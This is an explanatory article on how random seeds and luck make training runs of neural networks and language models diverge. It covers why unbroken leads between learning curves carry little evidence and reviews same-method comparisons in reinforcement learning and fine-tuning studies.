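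A fork of this kind acts like a large run offset, because one early event separates the curves for a long time. The separation can still be temporary. *Eddeep* (2026), which presents a system for correcting distortions in brain scans, trained one of its networks with six seeds. The error stayed at its starting level for a while and then dropped abruptly. For most seeds the drop came after 4 to 12 passes through the data, but for one it took 47. All six then reached nearly the same error. Comparing the late starter with another run at pass 40 would have shown a large gap that had lasted almost from the beginning, even though both runs used the same method.

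Very small changes can make training runs diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed as little as one weight in one copy, and trained both with identical data and identical randomness. A change near the start reliably sent the copies to different solutions, but the same change later in training did not. Pretrained networks were far more stable than networks with random weights, which is somewhat reassuring for teams that fine-tune, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. The solutions differed in their weights and internal workings, but Kwok and colleagues trained the networks until they performed similarly, so different solutions don't necessarily mean different scores.

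*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, varies with the initial weights and the data order. Across five models that differed in both, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs are too few to rank the two sources, but they suggest that the initial weights, which are drawn once before training, can matter about as much as the data order, which adds randomness throughout training.

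There are fewer repeated runs of large language models, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a set for small ones. It added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run. Most runs of a given size followed similar paths. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Their weights had begun to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. But predicting final accuracy reliably from the weights required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so for most of training, even a detailed record of the weights didn't show which run would finish ahead.

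### How much of the luck belongs to the test

A run can also lead on the test without being the better model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) reports training an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After the longest training, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs. Jordan calculated that it would be 0.145 points if each run's mistakes on different images were independent, like tosses of separate biased coins, so very little variation remained to explain. On an unlimited supply of new images, the estimated standard deviation was only 0.033 points.

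Jordan also showed this by splitting the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half, so their advantage had mostly been luck on particular images. This also weakens Picard's reading, since nearly all of the spread between seeds in ordinary image training could come from which images are in the test set.

The resulting leads can still be long. van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers during training with its final answers and found that agreement rose until the end of training. As a model settles on its answers, it tends to get the same questions right or wrong by chance from one checkpoint to the next.

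Jordan's result has important exceptions. After only four passes through the training data, runs differed by an estimated 0.52 points on new images. Fine-tuning BERT-large on a small dataset gave a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on new examples. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Runs also varied more when the test images were of a different kind from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs.

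Safety fine-tuning may be closer to these exceptions than to the main result, because it is often short and safety tests often use prompts unlike the training examples. In the Greek fine-tuning project, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. Independent mistakes on particular questions can't produce more than the usual sampling variance, so at least half of the variation between their runs must have come from something broader, such as one run being better at the task.

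### How a falling learning rate locks in a lead

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it during training, so later steps add less random variation than earlier ones.

The arcsine figures assume that steps of any size are as likely to come early as late. Take three steps of sizes 5, 4 and 3, each equally likely to favour A or B. If their order is random, the same side leads after every step 62.5% of the time. The figure is 75% if the steps shrink from 5 to 4 to 3, and 50% if they grow from 3 to 4 to 5. If each step is half the size of the one before, the side that wins the first step leads throughout, because the later steps combined are too small to reverse its lead.

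*Straight to Zero* (2025) recommends lowering the learning rate linearly to zero when training language models. If the random part of each step shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, its variance shrinks with the square of that rate, and 87.5% of the total variance has accumulated by halfway through training. The run that leads at halfway then finishes ahead 88% of the time, compared with 75% in an ordinary random walk. The methods are still equally good in this calculation, and the lead is safer only because the remaining steps add little randomness.

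Qiu and colleagues give evidence that luck does accumulate in this way. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, with several seeds. They subtracted the part of each run's loss that no amount of training could remove, then divided the resulting curve by its final value. If the luck at different steps had been unrelated, dividing by a noisy final value would have added variation. Instead, when the learning rate fell, the division brought the curves of different runs much closer together over a large part of training, which means that a run with an unusually high loss in that period tended to finish high too. The remaining variation fitted a formula in which the luck still to come depends on the current learning rate and on how much training is left.

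A smaller learning rate can also make the locked-in gap small. In five-seed tests of a 111-million-parameter model, *Straight to Zero* found very little variation in final loss, except when the learning rate stayed constant at the highest value tested. But a run leads throughout as long as the gap keeps its sign, which a tiny gap can do as easily as a large one if nothing disturbs it.

Luck can keep one run ahead throughout training, but a real difference between methods can make their curves cross. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight updates, on language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. The loss curves sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell. Qiu and colleagues' model suggests one possible reason. Noisy steps add a penalty to the loss that is proportional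 to the learning rate, so a method with noisier steps can trail for most of training and then gain more when the penalty disappears. Wen and colleagues advise comparing optimizers only at the end of training.

Smaller changes seem to reorder runs less often. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared different lengths of warmup, the opening period in which the learning rate rises. In 128 branches of a 100-million-parameter model's training, lowering the learning rate mostly preserved the order of the warmup lengths. But every branch used the same seed, so the preserved order doesn't show that the leading warmup lengths were better. A run that led by luck would also keep its place when the learning rate fell.

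## How much evidence does a lead throughout carry?

A lead throughout is common between equal methods, but it is more common when one method is better, so it is some evidence that the leading method is better. We measure the strength of this evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which here is the probability that A's run leads throughout if A is better, divided by the probability that it does so if the methods are equal. If this ratio is 2, seeing the lead should double the odds of "better" against "equal".

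For the calculation, suppose the gap between the team's two runs starts at zero and changes in ten independent steps, each drawn from the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution. If the methods are equal, the final gap averages zero with a standard deviation of, say, 3 points. If A is better, the real difference adds a constant amount, the *drift*, to each step. A drift of 0.3 points puts A ahead by an average of 3 points at the end, which is one standard deviation of the final gap.

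### From single checkpoints to an unbroken lead

The chance a_k that A's run is ahead at checkpoint k, whatever happened before, comes straight from a table of the normal distribution. With this drift it rises from 62% at the first checkpoint to 84% at the tenth. The chance q_n that A's run is ahead at all of the first n checkpoints follows from these values by a recursion:

n·q_n = a₁·q_(n−1) + a₂·q_(n−2) + … + a_n·q₀, with q₀ = 1.

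The proof is short for two steps, x and y. Both orders are equally likely, so 2q₂ is the average number of orders in which A stays ahead. If x + y is negative, A stays ahead in neither order. If x + y is positive, it stays ahead in one order if only one step is positive, and in both orders if both steps are. The average is therefore a₂ (the chance of a positive total) plus a₁² (the chance of two positive steps), which matches the recursion.

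For any number of steps, the recursion comes from an identity of Sparre Andersen's, which is often named after Frank Spitzer. *Universal First-passage Properties of Discrete-time Random Walks and Levy Flights* (2009) gives it as an equation between two series:

Σ q_n sⁿ = exp(Σ a_k sᵏ / k).

Differentiating both sides, multiplying by s and matching the coefficients of sⁿ gives the recursion. *Asymptotics for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks and Lévy Flights* (2018) points out that the left side depends on the walk's whole history, while the right side depends only on its position at individual times.

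If A is better by 3 points, the recursion gives q₁ = 0.624, q₂ = 0.531, q₃ = 0.486 and finally q₁₀ = 0.402. If the methods are equal, every a_k is one half and q₁₀ is 0.176, which agrees with the coin-tossing formula. If A is worse by 3 points, q₁₀ is 0.043.

A lead by A at all ten checkpoints is therefore 2.3 times as likely when A is better as when the methods are equal, and 9.3 times as likely as when A is worse. Treating the ten comparisons as independent would give ratios of 60 and more than 100,000 instead.

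The same numbers give the chance of a partial lead. The argument about the position of the peak still holds with drift, so the chance that A leads at exactly k of ten checkpoints is the chance that it leads at all of the first k, multiplied by the chance that it trails at all of the first 10 − k.

| Checkpoints at which A leads | A better by 3 points | Equal methods | A worse by 3 points | Better : worse |
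|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.2% | 17.6% | 4.3% | 9.3 |
| 9 | 15.3% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| 7 | 7.0% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 5.5% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 1.0 |

Drift makes the U-shaped distribution lopsided but leaves a peak at each end. Fang and colleagues give the formula for its limit in long walks, which still rises toward both 0 and 1. A run of the worse method is more likely to lead at all ten checkpoints than at exactly eight.

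A lead throughout is stronger evidence if the team thinks a larger difference is plausible. The better-to-worse ratio is only 3.0 for an advantage of 1.5 points and about 120 for 6 points, although a 6-point difference would usually be obvious from the final scores.

Testing the same two runs more often adds little. As the number of checkpoints grows without limit, the ratio for a 3-point advantage rises from 9.3 to just 13. Longer training is another matter, provided that the drift continues. *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026) derives Spitzer's formula for the chance of staying ahead forever,

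exp(−Σ P(not ahead at k) / k),

where the sum covers every k from 1 upward. With a drift of 0.3 points per step, A's run has a 37% chance of never falling behind, however long training lasts. Between equal methods that chance shrinks to zero.

### Updating a belief

Suppose that before training, the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the methods are equally good, a 25% chance that A is 3 points better and a 25% chance that A is 3 points worse. Real differences can take any value, but using three possibilities keeps the arithmetic short. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

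For a lead at all ten checkpoints, the products are 0.25 × 0.402 = 0.100 for "better", 0.5 × 0.176 = 0.088 for "equal" and 0.25 × 0.043 = 0.011 for "worse". Dividing each by their total of 0.199 gives the third row of the table.

| What the team knows | A better | Equal | A worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A finished ahead | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| A led at all ten checkpoints | 50% | 44% | 5% |
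| A led at all ten and finished 1.5 points ahead | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| A led at all ten and finished 6 points ahead | 68% | 30% | 1% |

The lead throughout doubles the probability that A is better, from 25% to 50%. But most of that increase comes from A's finishing ahead at all, which would have raised it to 42%. (Multiplying as though the checkpoints were independent would have given 97%.)

The fourth row may look wrong because learning that A finished 1.5 points ahead lowers the probability that A is better, even though the team already knew that A had led throughout.

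### Why only the final gap counts

With constant drift and a known step variance, the final gap contains all the information that the curves hold about which method is better. To see why, write μ for the drift, σ² for the variance of a step and x for the size of one step. The probability density of that step is proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) = exp(−x² / 2σ²) × exp(μx/σ² − μ² / 2σ²).

The first factor on the right does not contain μ, so it cancels when we compare two possible drifts. Multiplying the second factor over all n steps turns the individual steps into their sum, which is the final gap G. The likelihood ratio between a drift of μ and no drift is therefore

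exp(μG/σ² − nμ² / 2σ²).

The final gap is the only feature of the path that appears in this formula, so two pairs of runs with the same final gap provide the same evidence, even if A led throughout in one pair and trailed until the last checkpoint in the other.

For the team, this ratio is exp((3G − 4.5)/9), where G is A's final lead in points. It equals 1 when A finishes 1.5 points ahead, so any smaller lead favours the methods being equal over A being 3 points better. When the alternative is that A is 3 points worse, the ratio is 2.7 for a final lead of 1.5 points and 55 for a lead of 6 points. The earlier figure of 9.3 applies to someone who knows that A led throughout but hasn't seen the size of its final lead.

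A lead throughout tells someone who hasn't seen the final gap that it is probably larger than usual. Between equal methods, a run that finishes ahead leads by 2.4 points on average at the end, but one that led at all ten checkpoints leads by 3.3. The second figure is calculated from a version of Spitzer's identity that also tracks the walk's position, which appears in *Green function for an asymptotically stable random walk in a half space* (2022). A team that can read the final gap off the plot doesn't need this indirect clue.

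Coin tossing shows the same thing without calculus. Suppose 20 tosses give 14 heads and 6 tails. If the coin lands heads with probability p, every order of those tosses has the same probability, p¹⁴(1 − p)⁶, so the order is no evidence about whether the coin is fair. Given that score, the chance that heads led after every toss is (14 − 6)/(14 + 6), or 40%, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. This follows from the *ballot theorem*, which Feller traces to W. A. Whitworth in 1878. A score of 14 to 6 is 5.2 times as likely with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as with a fair one, and that ratio is the same whether or not heads led throughout.

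Unbroken leads are fairly common even when the runs finish level. Sparre Andersen proved that if a walk of n steps ends at zero, the number of earlier points at which it is positive is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. So when two runs finish practically level at the tenth checkpoint, there is a 20% chance that one of them led at all nine earlier checkpoints. Such a plot provides no evidence about which method is better, despite the long lead.

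### When the shape of the curves matters

The proof assumes that the advantage is constant. Suppose instead that A's method helps only early on, so that the drift is 0.6 points for five steps and zero afterward. The later steps then contain only noise, so all the evidence is in the gap at halfway rather than the final gap. In general, the likelihood ratio weights each step by its expected drift divided by its variance, and the final gap contains all the evidence only when those weights are equal.

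If the drift and standard deviation of a step both shrink in proportion to a falling learning rate, the variance shrinks faster than the drift, so late steps deserve more weight than early ones. A team can use this only if it has good reason to expect a particular pattern before seeing the curves. If it knows nothing about how the advantage changes, each step provides information only about its own drift, and the final gap is again the best estimate of the total advantage.

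The step variance may also be unknown. If the gap typically moves by half a point between checkpoints, the total of ten steps has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so a final gap of 4 points is impressive. If it typically moves by 4 points, the standard deviation is 12.6 points and the same final gap means very little. An unbroken lead suggests that the steps were small, which is useful to a reader who knows only the final gap. But a reader who has the plot can see the steps directly. For that reader an unbroken lead adds nothing, because it depends only on the order of those steps, and every order is equally likely whatever the drift and variance.

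A run offset causes a worse problem, because no analysis of one run of each method can distinguish it from a better method. If A's method adds 3 points at every checkpoint and A's run has no lasting luck, the gap stays around 3 points. If the methods are equal and A's run has 3 points of lasting luck, every possible pair of curves has exactly the same probability as in the first case.

The team then has to rely on what it knows from elsewhere. Suppose that real differences between methods like these have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that offsets between two runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, both with normal distributions. When the gap holds steady at 3 points, the best estimate of the real difference is

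3 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.6 points,

and there is a 75% chance that A is better at all. If the standard deviation of the offsets were half a point, the estimate would be 2.4 points and A would almost certainly be better. The two plots would look the same. What separates them is the size of the offsets, which the team can learn only by repeating runs.

### Darwin's plants

Repeating runs creates a new way to overcount the evidence. With several seeds per method, a natural plot pairs A's best seed with B's best, second best with second best, and so on. Galton made this sorted comparison with Darwin's data.

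Darwin compared the heights of maize plants grown from cross-fertilised and self-fertilised seed. Galton ranked each group by height and compared plants of equal rank, and the crossed plant was taller in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Feller calculated that the crossed plants would win at least 13 comparisons with probability 3/16 even if crossing had no effect on height, so the result is weak evidence that crossing helps.

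That figure can be derived from a running total over all 30 plants, taken from tallest to shortest. The total rises by one at each crossed plant and falls by one at each self-fertilised plant, so it ends at zero because there are 15 of each. The crossed plant of rank k is taller than the self-fertilised plant of rank k exactly when the total is above zero after 2k − 1 plants. The number of wins is therefore the number of odd-numbered steps at which a walk that must return to zero is positive.

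Kai Lai Chung and Feller proved in 1949 that with r plants of each kind, each number of wins from 0 to r has probability 1/(r + 1). With 15 plants of each kind there are 16 possible results, and three of them (13, 14 and 15 wins) are at least as good as Galton's 13.

The law is easy to check by hand with two plants of each kind. If C stands for crossed and S for self-fertilised, the orders CCSS and CSCS give two wins, CSSC and SCCS give one, and SCSC and SSCC give none.

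*On Galton's Rank Order Test* (Sarkadi, 1961) gives a short general proof. Any order with at least one win has a shortest opening stretch that brings the total to +1, followed by a shortest stretch that brings the total back to 0. Swapping these two stretches turns CSCS into SCCS, for example. The swap always lowers the number of wins by exactly one and is reversible, so there are as many orders with 15 wins as with 14, as many with 14 as with 13, and so on down to zero.

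The random walk in the arcsine law can end anywhere, so extreme splits of time in the lead are the most common. Requiring the walk to end at zero removes the paths that finish far from zero, and the U-shaped distribution becomes flat.

Galton's original report, which Darwin printed in full in *Cross and Self Fertilisation*, complicates Feller's story. The plants grew in four pots, with 3, 3, 5 and 4 pairs. Galton ranked them within each pot, found the crossed plants ahead in all but two of the 15 comparisons, and concluded that a crossed series would "always be found to exceed a self-fertilised series". Ranking within pots makes this result less likely to arise by luck. If crossing made no difference, each pot would be equally likely to give any number of wins from zero to its number of pairs. That makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 480 equally likely combinations, of which only 15 include at least 13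 wins, a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Galton also put all the plants into a single ranking, where the crossed plants again win 13 of 15, and Feller's 3/16 is correct for that ranking.

Darwin's table also contains better evidence than either ranking. He had paired seeds that germinated at the same time and planted them on opposite sides of a pot. The crossed plant was taller in 13 of the 15 original, unsorted pairs. If crossing had no effect, each pair would be close to a fair coin toss, and 13 or more wins would have a probability of 0.4%. The probability of getting 13 or more out of 15 by chance can thus be 0.4%, 3% or 19%, depending on how the pairs were formed.

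Counting wins ignores the size of the differences, and the two losses in the original pairs were large, at about 8 and 6 inches. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) recounts that R. A. Fisher later analysed the differences themselves, using a standard t-test and a new test that did not assume a bell-shaped distribution, and got very similar results. The t-test gives a two-sided p-value just under 5% for Darwin's table. Galton may well have been right about the maize, but sorting the plants had weakened the argument.

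### Best seed against best seed

Suppose the team now runs each method with five seeds, ranks each method's runs by final score, and compares the best with the best, the second with the second, and so on. A wins all five comparisons. If the methods were equal, the chance of this would be 1/6, or 17%. It would be (1/2)⁵, or 3%, if the comparisons were independent, but ranking the runs makes them dependent. B could also have won all five, so the chance that one method or the other does so is a third. With ten seeds each, the chance that either method wins every comparison is still 18%. The chance that A does so by luck falls to 5% only with 19 seeds per method.

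The plotted scores can give much stronger evidence than the number of wins. Five scores from A and five from B can fall in 252 orders, and A wins at every rank in 42 of them. In one of those 42, all five of A's runs beat all five of B's, which would happen only 0.4% of the time if the methods were equal. In another, the scores alternate between A and B from best to worst, starting with A. Both orders count as five wins out of five, but a test that compares every run of A with every run of B would distinguish them.

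Sorted plots are still useful for describing results. *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018) measures how far one group is from being better at every level by the share of ranks at which it loses. In one example, the first group has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second has an average of 105 and a standard deviation of 20. The second group is better on average but loses at about 30% of ranks, all at the bottom. If these were the scores of two training methods, a team that could do only one run might reasonably prefer the method with the lower average, because its bad runs score higher than the other method's bad runs.

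## What happens when a reinforcement learning method is compared with itself?

Any gap between two curves from the same method is luck. To measure that luck directly, researchers can run one method many times with different seeds, divide the runs into two groups, and compare the groups as though they came from different methods. This *same-method comparison* requires no theory of how gaps behave, and it also shows how large run offsets are.

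### One method, two average curves

In the best-known example, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah to run. They used TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the robot's behaviour. They trained it ten times with the same settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves were clearly separate. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation within each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, even though both groups used the same algorithm.

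Those two numbers aren't consistent with a single test. If the researchers had compared five scores with five others, a t of −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, or at most 0.0008 in the version of the test that allows for unequal variation. The caption mentions an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". An earlier workshop paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), reports the same t and p for the same kind of split, so this is apparently the same experiment. It also compares two TRPO settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and gives an overall t of −0.13 with p = 0.23, though a single test with t so close to zero would give a p-value of about 0.9. Most likely the researchers ran a separate test at each point in training, then averaged the t values and the p-values.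 Positive and negative t values would have cancelled when the lead changed sides, but p-values are never negative, so they couldn't cancel.

It is less clear what counted as a sample in each of these tests. Islam and colleagues mention "sample rollouts" in one footnote, which suggests that each sample was a single attempt at the task rather than a whole training run. If so, the p-value overstates the evidence, because all attempts by one trained robot are affected by the same chance events in its training.

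There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and only one puts the five best runs together, so a random split has a 0.8% chance of separating the runs completely. Islam and colleagues wanted to know whether seeds alone *could* produce significantly different curves. One example is enough to show that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often. When the researchers split ten Hopper runs the same way, they got t = 2.22 and p = 0.18.

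Averaging five runs per side makes the gap smaller but doesn't make an unbroken lead any rarer. If the gap between single runs is an even random walk, the gap between two averages is an even random walk with smaller steps, so one side still leads at all ten checkpoints 35% of the time. The chance of an unbroken lead also stays the same if each run has a normally distributed offset plus normally distributed noise at each checkpoint, because averaging shrinks both in the same proportion. Curves that never cross therefore mean no more in a plot of averages than in a plot of two single runs, even though the averages look more trustworthy.

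Five runs was typical at the time. Of the seven well-known papers Henderson and colleagues tabulated, only one averaged more than five runs, and two averaged only their best runs. Islam and colleagues point out that some public training code included a tool for finding the best seed.

### Algo1 against Algo2

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compare DDPG, another standard algorithm, with itself. They present two copies of the same implementation as two famous algorithms, Algo1 and Algo2, and reveal that they are identical only several pages later. They plot the average of five HalfCheetah runs for each. Algo1 is ahead, and the 95% confidence intervals barely overlap. They then reduce each run to its average performance over the last 100 test episodes, so that each sample is a run. Welch's t-test gives p = 0.031. A bootstrap, which redraws the observed scores many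 times to see how much the averages vary, puts the difference between 259 and 1,564 points. Both tests wrongly indicate that Algo1 is better.

A test with a 5% threshold should wrongly find a difference between equal methods one time in twenty, so this example could be bad luck. To measure the true error rate, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG and tested one against the other. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test somewhat more than 5%. The researchers suspect that Welch's test exceeded 5% because the 42 scores seemed to form two clusters rather than a single bell curve.

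These error rates are well below the 11% to 34% that Reimers and Gurevych found when they counted test items as samples. Counting runs as samples instead avoids most of these errors, even with only five runs per group.

Welch's test found a difference between two identical algorithms with five runs of each, and with so few runs it can also miss a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding random noise to the robot's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037, so the two versions probably do differ.

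### When three runs happen to agree

Faster simulators have since made much larger experiments practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained robots with eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with 20 seeds per combination. The robot earns a reward for its task, such as reaching a goal, and unsafe behaviour, such as touching a hazard, counts against it. The paper plots the same learning curves twice, once with three seeds and once with all 20. With three, the confidence bands overlap for most of training, and the order of the algorithms is unclear.

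The width of those bands depends heavily on the number of runs. On average, the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful behaviour.

On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of three runs has a 22% chance of being less than half the true value. The reader of a three-seed plot can't tell when this has happened, since the interval is calculated from the same three runs.

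### Repeated runs of language models

Runs of the same method can also differ greatly when they train a language model, which might be expected to vary less because it starts with a great deal of knowledge and these robots start with none. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) reports four runs of plain GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Two runs finished at 7.7% accuracy and the other two at 43% to 47%. A team that compared two of these runs would have seen a gap of at least 35 points in four of the six possible pairs, even though both runs used the same method.

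The spread can also depend on the task. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) presents a method that trains an input image instead of the model's weights. On a task called ToolMind, three runs that began with the same image scored between 68.4% and 83.2%. The seed changed only the order of the prompts and the answers sampled during training. On four other tasks with the same model, the standard deviation was only 1.7 to 3.1 points. Even runs with similar scores can find different solutions. On one of these four tasks, a set of school mathematics problems, the three runs finished within three points of each other, but each final image was farther from the other two than from the starting image.

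*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on contest mathematics, and the choice of seed affects which method looks better. The paper measures the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for eight values of k from 1 to 256. With the seed used in the main experiment, the variant is ahead at all eight. With another seed, plain GRPO is ahead at six of the eight. The eight results for one seed come from the same pair of trained models, so leading at all eight is little more evidence than leading at one, as with checkpoints. Averaged across three seeds, the scores for a single attempt are almost identical, at 8.4% for the variant and 8.2% for GRPO. For 256 attempts, the variant leads with every seed, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, and that advantage may well be real.

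### The Greek model, trained three times

Scores can vary widely between seeds even in supervised fine-tuning, which lacks one of reinforcement learning's main sources of randomness, the sampling of the answers that the model trains on. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran one configuration of their Greek fine-tuning three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had been interpreting, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

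Two runs were nearly identical and one was far below them, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. In the low run, 41% of responses lacked the final answer line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The low run scored 35.6 on logic questions, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. Changing the seed made accuracy unreliable but had little effect on the language or length of the reasoning. All three models reasoned in Greek, using 132 to 152 words.

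Three runs are too few to show how large the variation is. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. One recipe effect on accuracy, of 6.9 points, passed the check even though it was smaller than the range between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had estimated it from 15 separately trained models, so it didn't depend on how any single run turned out.

### Papers in which the seed hardly matters

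Several other papers from 2026 report much smaller differences. The most reassuring is *The Illusion of Diversity*, which compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, on six mathematics benchmarks with two model sizes and three seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.40 to 0.60 points, and VEPO led by 1.9 to 2.4 points every time. If the true standard deviation was the same for both methods and both model sizes, the combined results put it between about 0.3 and 0.9 points.

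*WinDOM* (2026) trains small models to find the right place to click on a screen. Its three GRPO runs finished within a point of each other on all three tests, although the seed also determined which 8,000 prompts each run trained on. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which teaches models to solve sudoku puzzles from images, found similar agreement. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that repeated runs agreed to within about 2 points, even when one of them used a different learning rate. It also tested one checkpoint twice and concluded that most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the testing.

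*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a modest spread across three runs of its reinforcement learning stage, but all three started from the same checkpoint, which had already gone through two earlier stages of training. As the paper acknowledges, the spread therefore doesn't include variation from luck in those earlier stages.

| Study | What the runs trained on | Runs | Gap between best and worst run |
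|---|---|---|---|
| *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* | Number puzzles | 4 | about 39 points |
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | ToolMind | 3 | 14.8 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Reasoning in Greek (supervised) | 3 | 7.7 points |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | Factual questions | 3 | 2.0 points |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | Mathematics (plain GRPO, one attempt) | 3 | 1.1 points |
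| *WinDOM* | Locating items on a screen | 3 | 0.9 points |
| *AdaC-GRPO* | Sudoku from images | 3 | 0.7 points |

The lower half of the table is evidence that some training setups are stable, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks. If one run in ten collapsed, three runs would all look healthy 73% of the time, so a rare failure is easy to miss. Papers may also be a biased sample of training runs. Verma describes the published record of this kind of reinforcement learning as the small fraction of runs that worked.

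The papers show a hint of such selection. In *AdaC-GRPO*, *Feeling of Knowing* and *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the first or main run of the new method had the highest accuracy of its three runs. If the main run were no different from the repeats, this would happen in all three papers only 4% of the time. This is weak evidence, because we noticed the pattern only after looking at the results and it involves just three papers. But it is what we would expect if researchers adjust a method until one run looks good and then repeat it. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two network designs for game-playing agents, avoids the problem by fixing the rule for choosing all 30 seeds before the first run.

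*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which studies agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, reports a variance across seeds of 0.001 to 0.006 and describes it as small. Variance is in squared units, so this corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 to 8 percentage points, which is larger than VEPO's advantage over GRPO.

Using the same seeds for both methods seems to have made the comparison in *The Illusion of Diversity* less noisy. VEPO's lead had a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.2 to 0.3 points, whereas unrelated runs should have given about 0.6 to 0.8. A seed that was lucky for one method was apparently lucky for the other too. Sharing seeds doesn't reliably help, though. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the seed that gave GRPO its lowest single-attempt score gave the variant its highest.

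### What separates stable settings from unstable ones

Final scores vary most when some runs fail outright. Two of the four Countdown runs learned almost nothing, some CRAX robots never learned the harder tasks, and one of the three Greek models often failed to give its answer in the requested form. When every run succeeds, the final scores tend to be close. This suggests that stability depends largely on how near a setup is to failure.

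The starting model probably matters a great deal here. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so the model learns nothing from a question if every answer to it is wrong. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 48 problems per batch. If a model solves each problem 10% of the time, about 39 of the 48 groups will contain at least one correct answer. If it solves each problem only 0.1% of the time, fewer than one group per batch will on average, and early progress will depend on a few lucky samples.

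Supervised training beforehand can move a model out of that range. When *WinDOM* applied GRPO directly to a 2-billion-parameter base model, formatting errors dominated the early rewards and accuracy on the main test never exceeded 30%. Its three closely matched runs used a larger model that had already been trained on examples. Those runs all started from the same checkpoint, however, which may explain part of their agreement.

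Numerical precision can matter too. Reinforcement learning systems often use one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small mismatches affect what the model learns. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer at higher precision, the highest success rate they projected for the method rose from 52% to 61%. They also found that some design choices made training unstable only after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a short trial may not reveal the problem.

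Some methods may be more stable than others, which would be an advantage even if their good runs scored no higher. On Countdown, two methods that controlled the difficulty of the training problems avoided the collapse that plain GRPO suffered on the same seeds, with lowest scores of 19.2% and 25.1%. But the evidence is thin. If plain GRPO and one of these methods were equally likely to collapse, and two of their eight runs collapsed, both would be plain GRPO runs 21% of the time. A higher average doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Beyond Success Rates*, the more successful settings of two algorithms often varied more between seeds.

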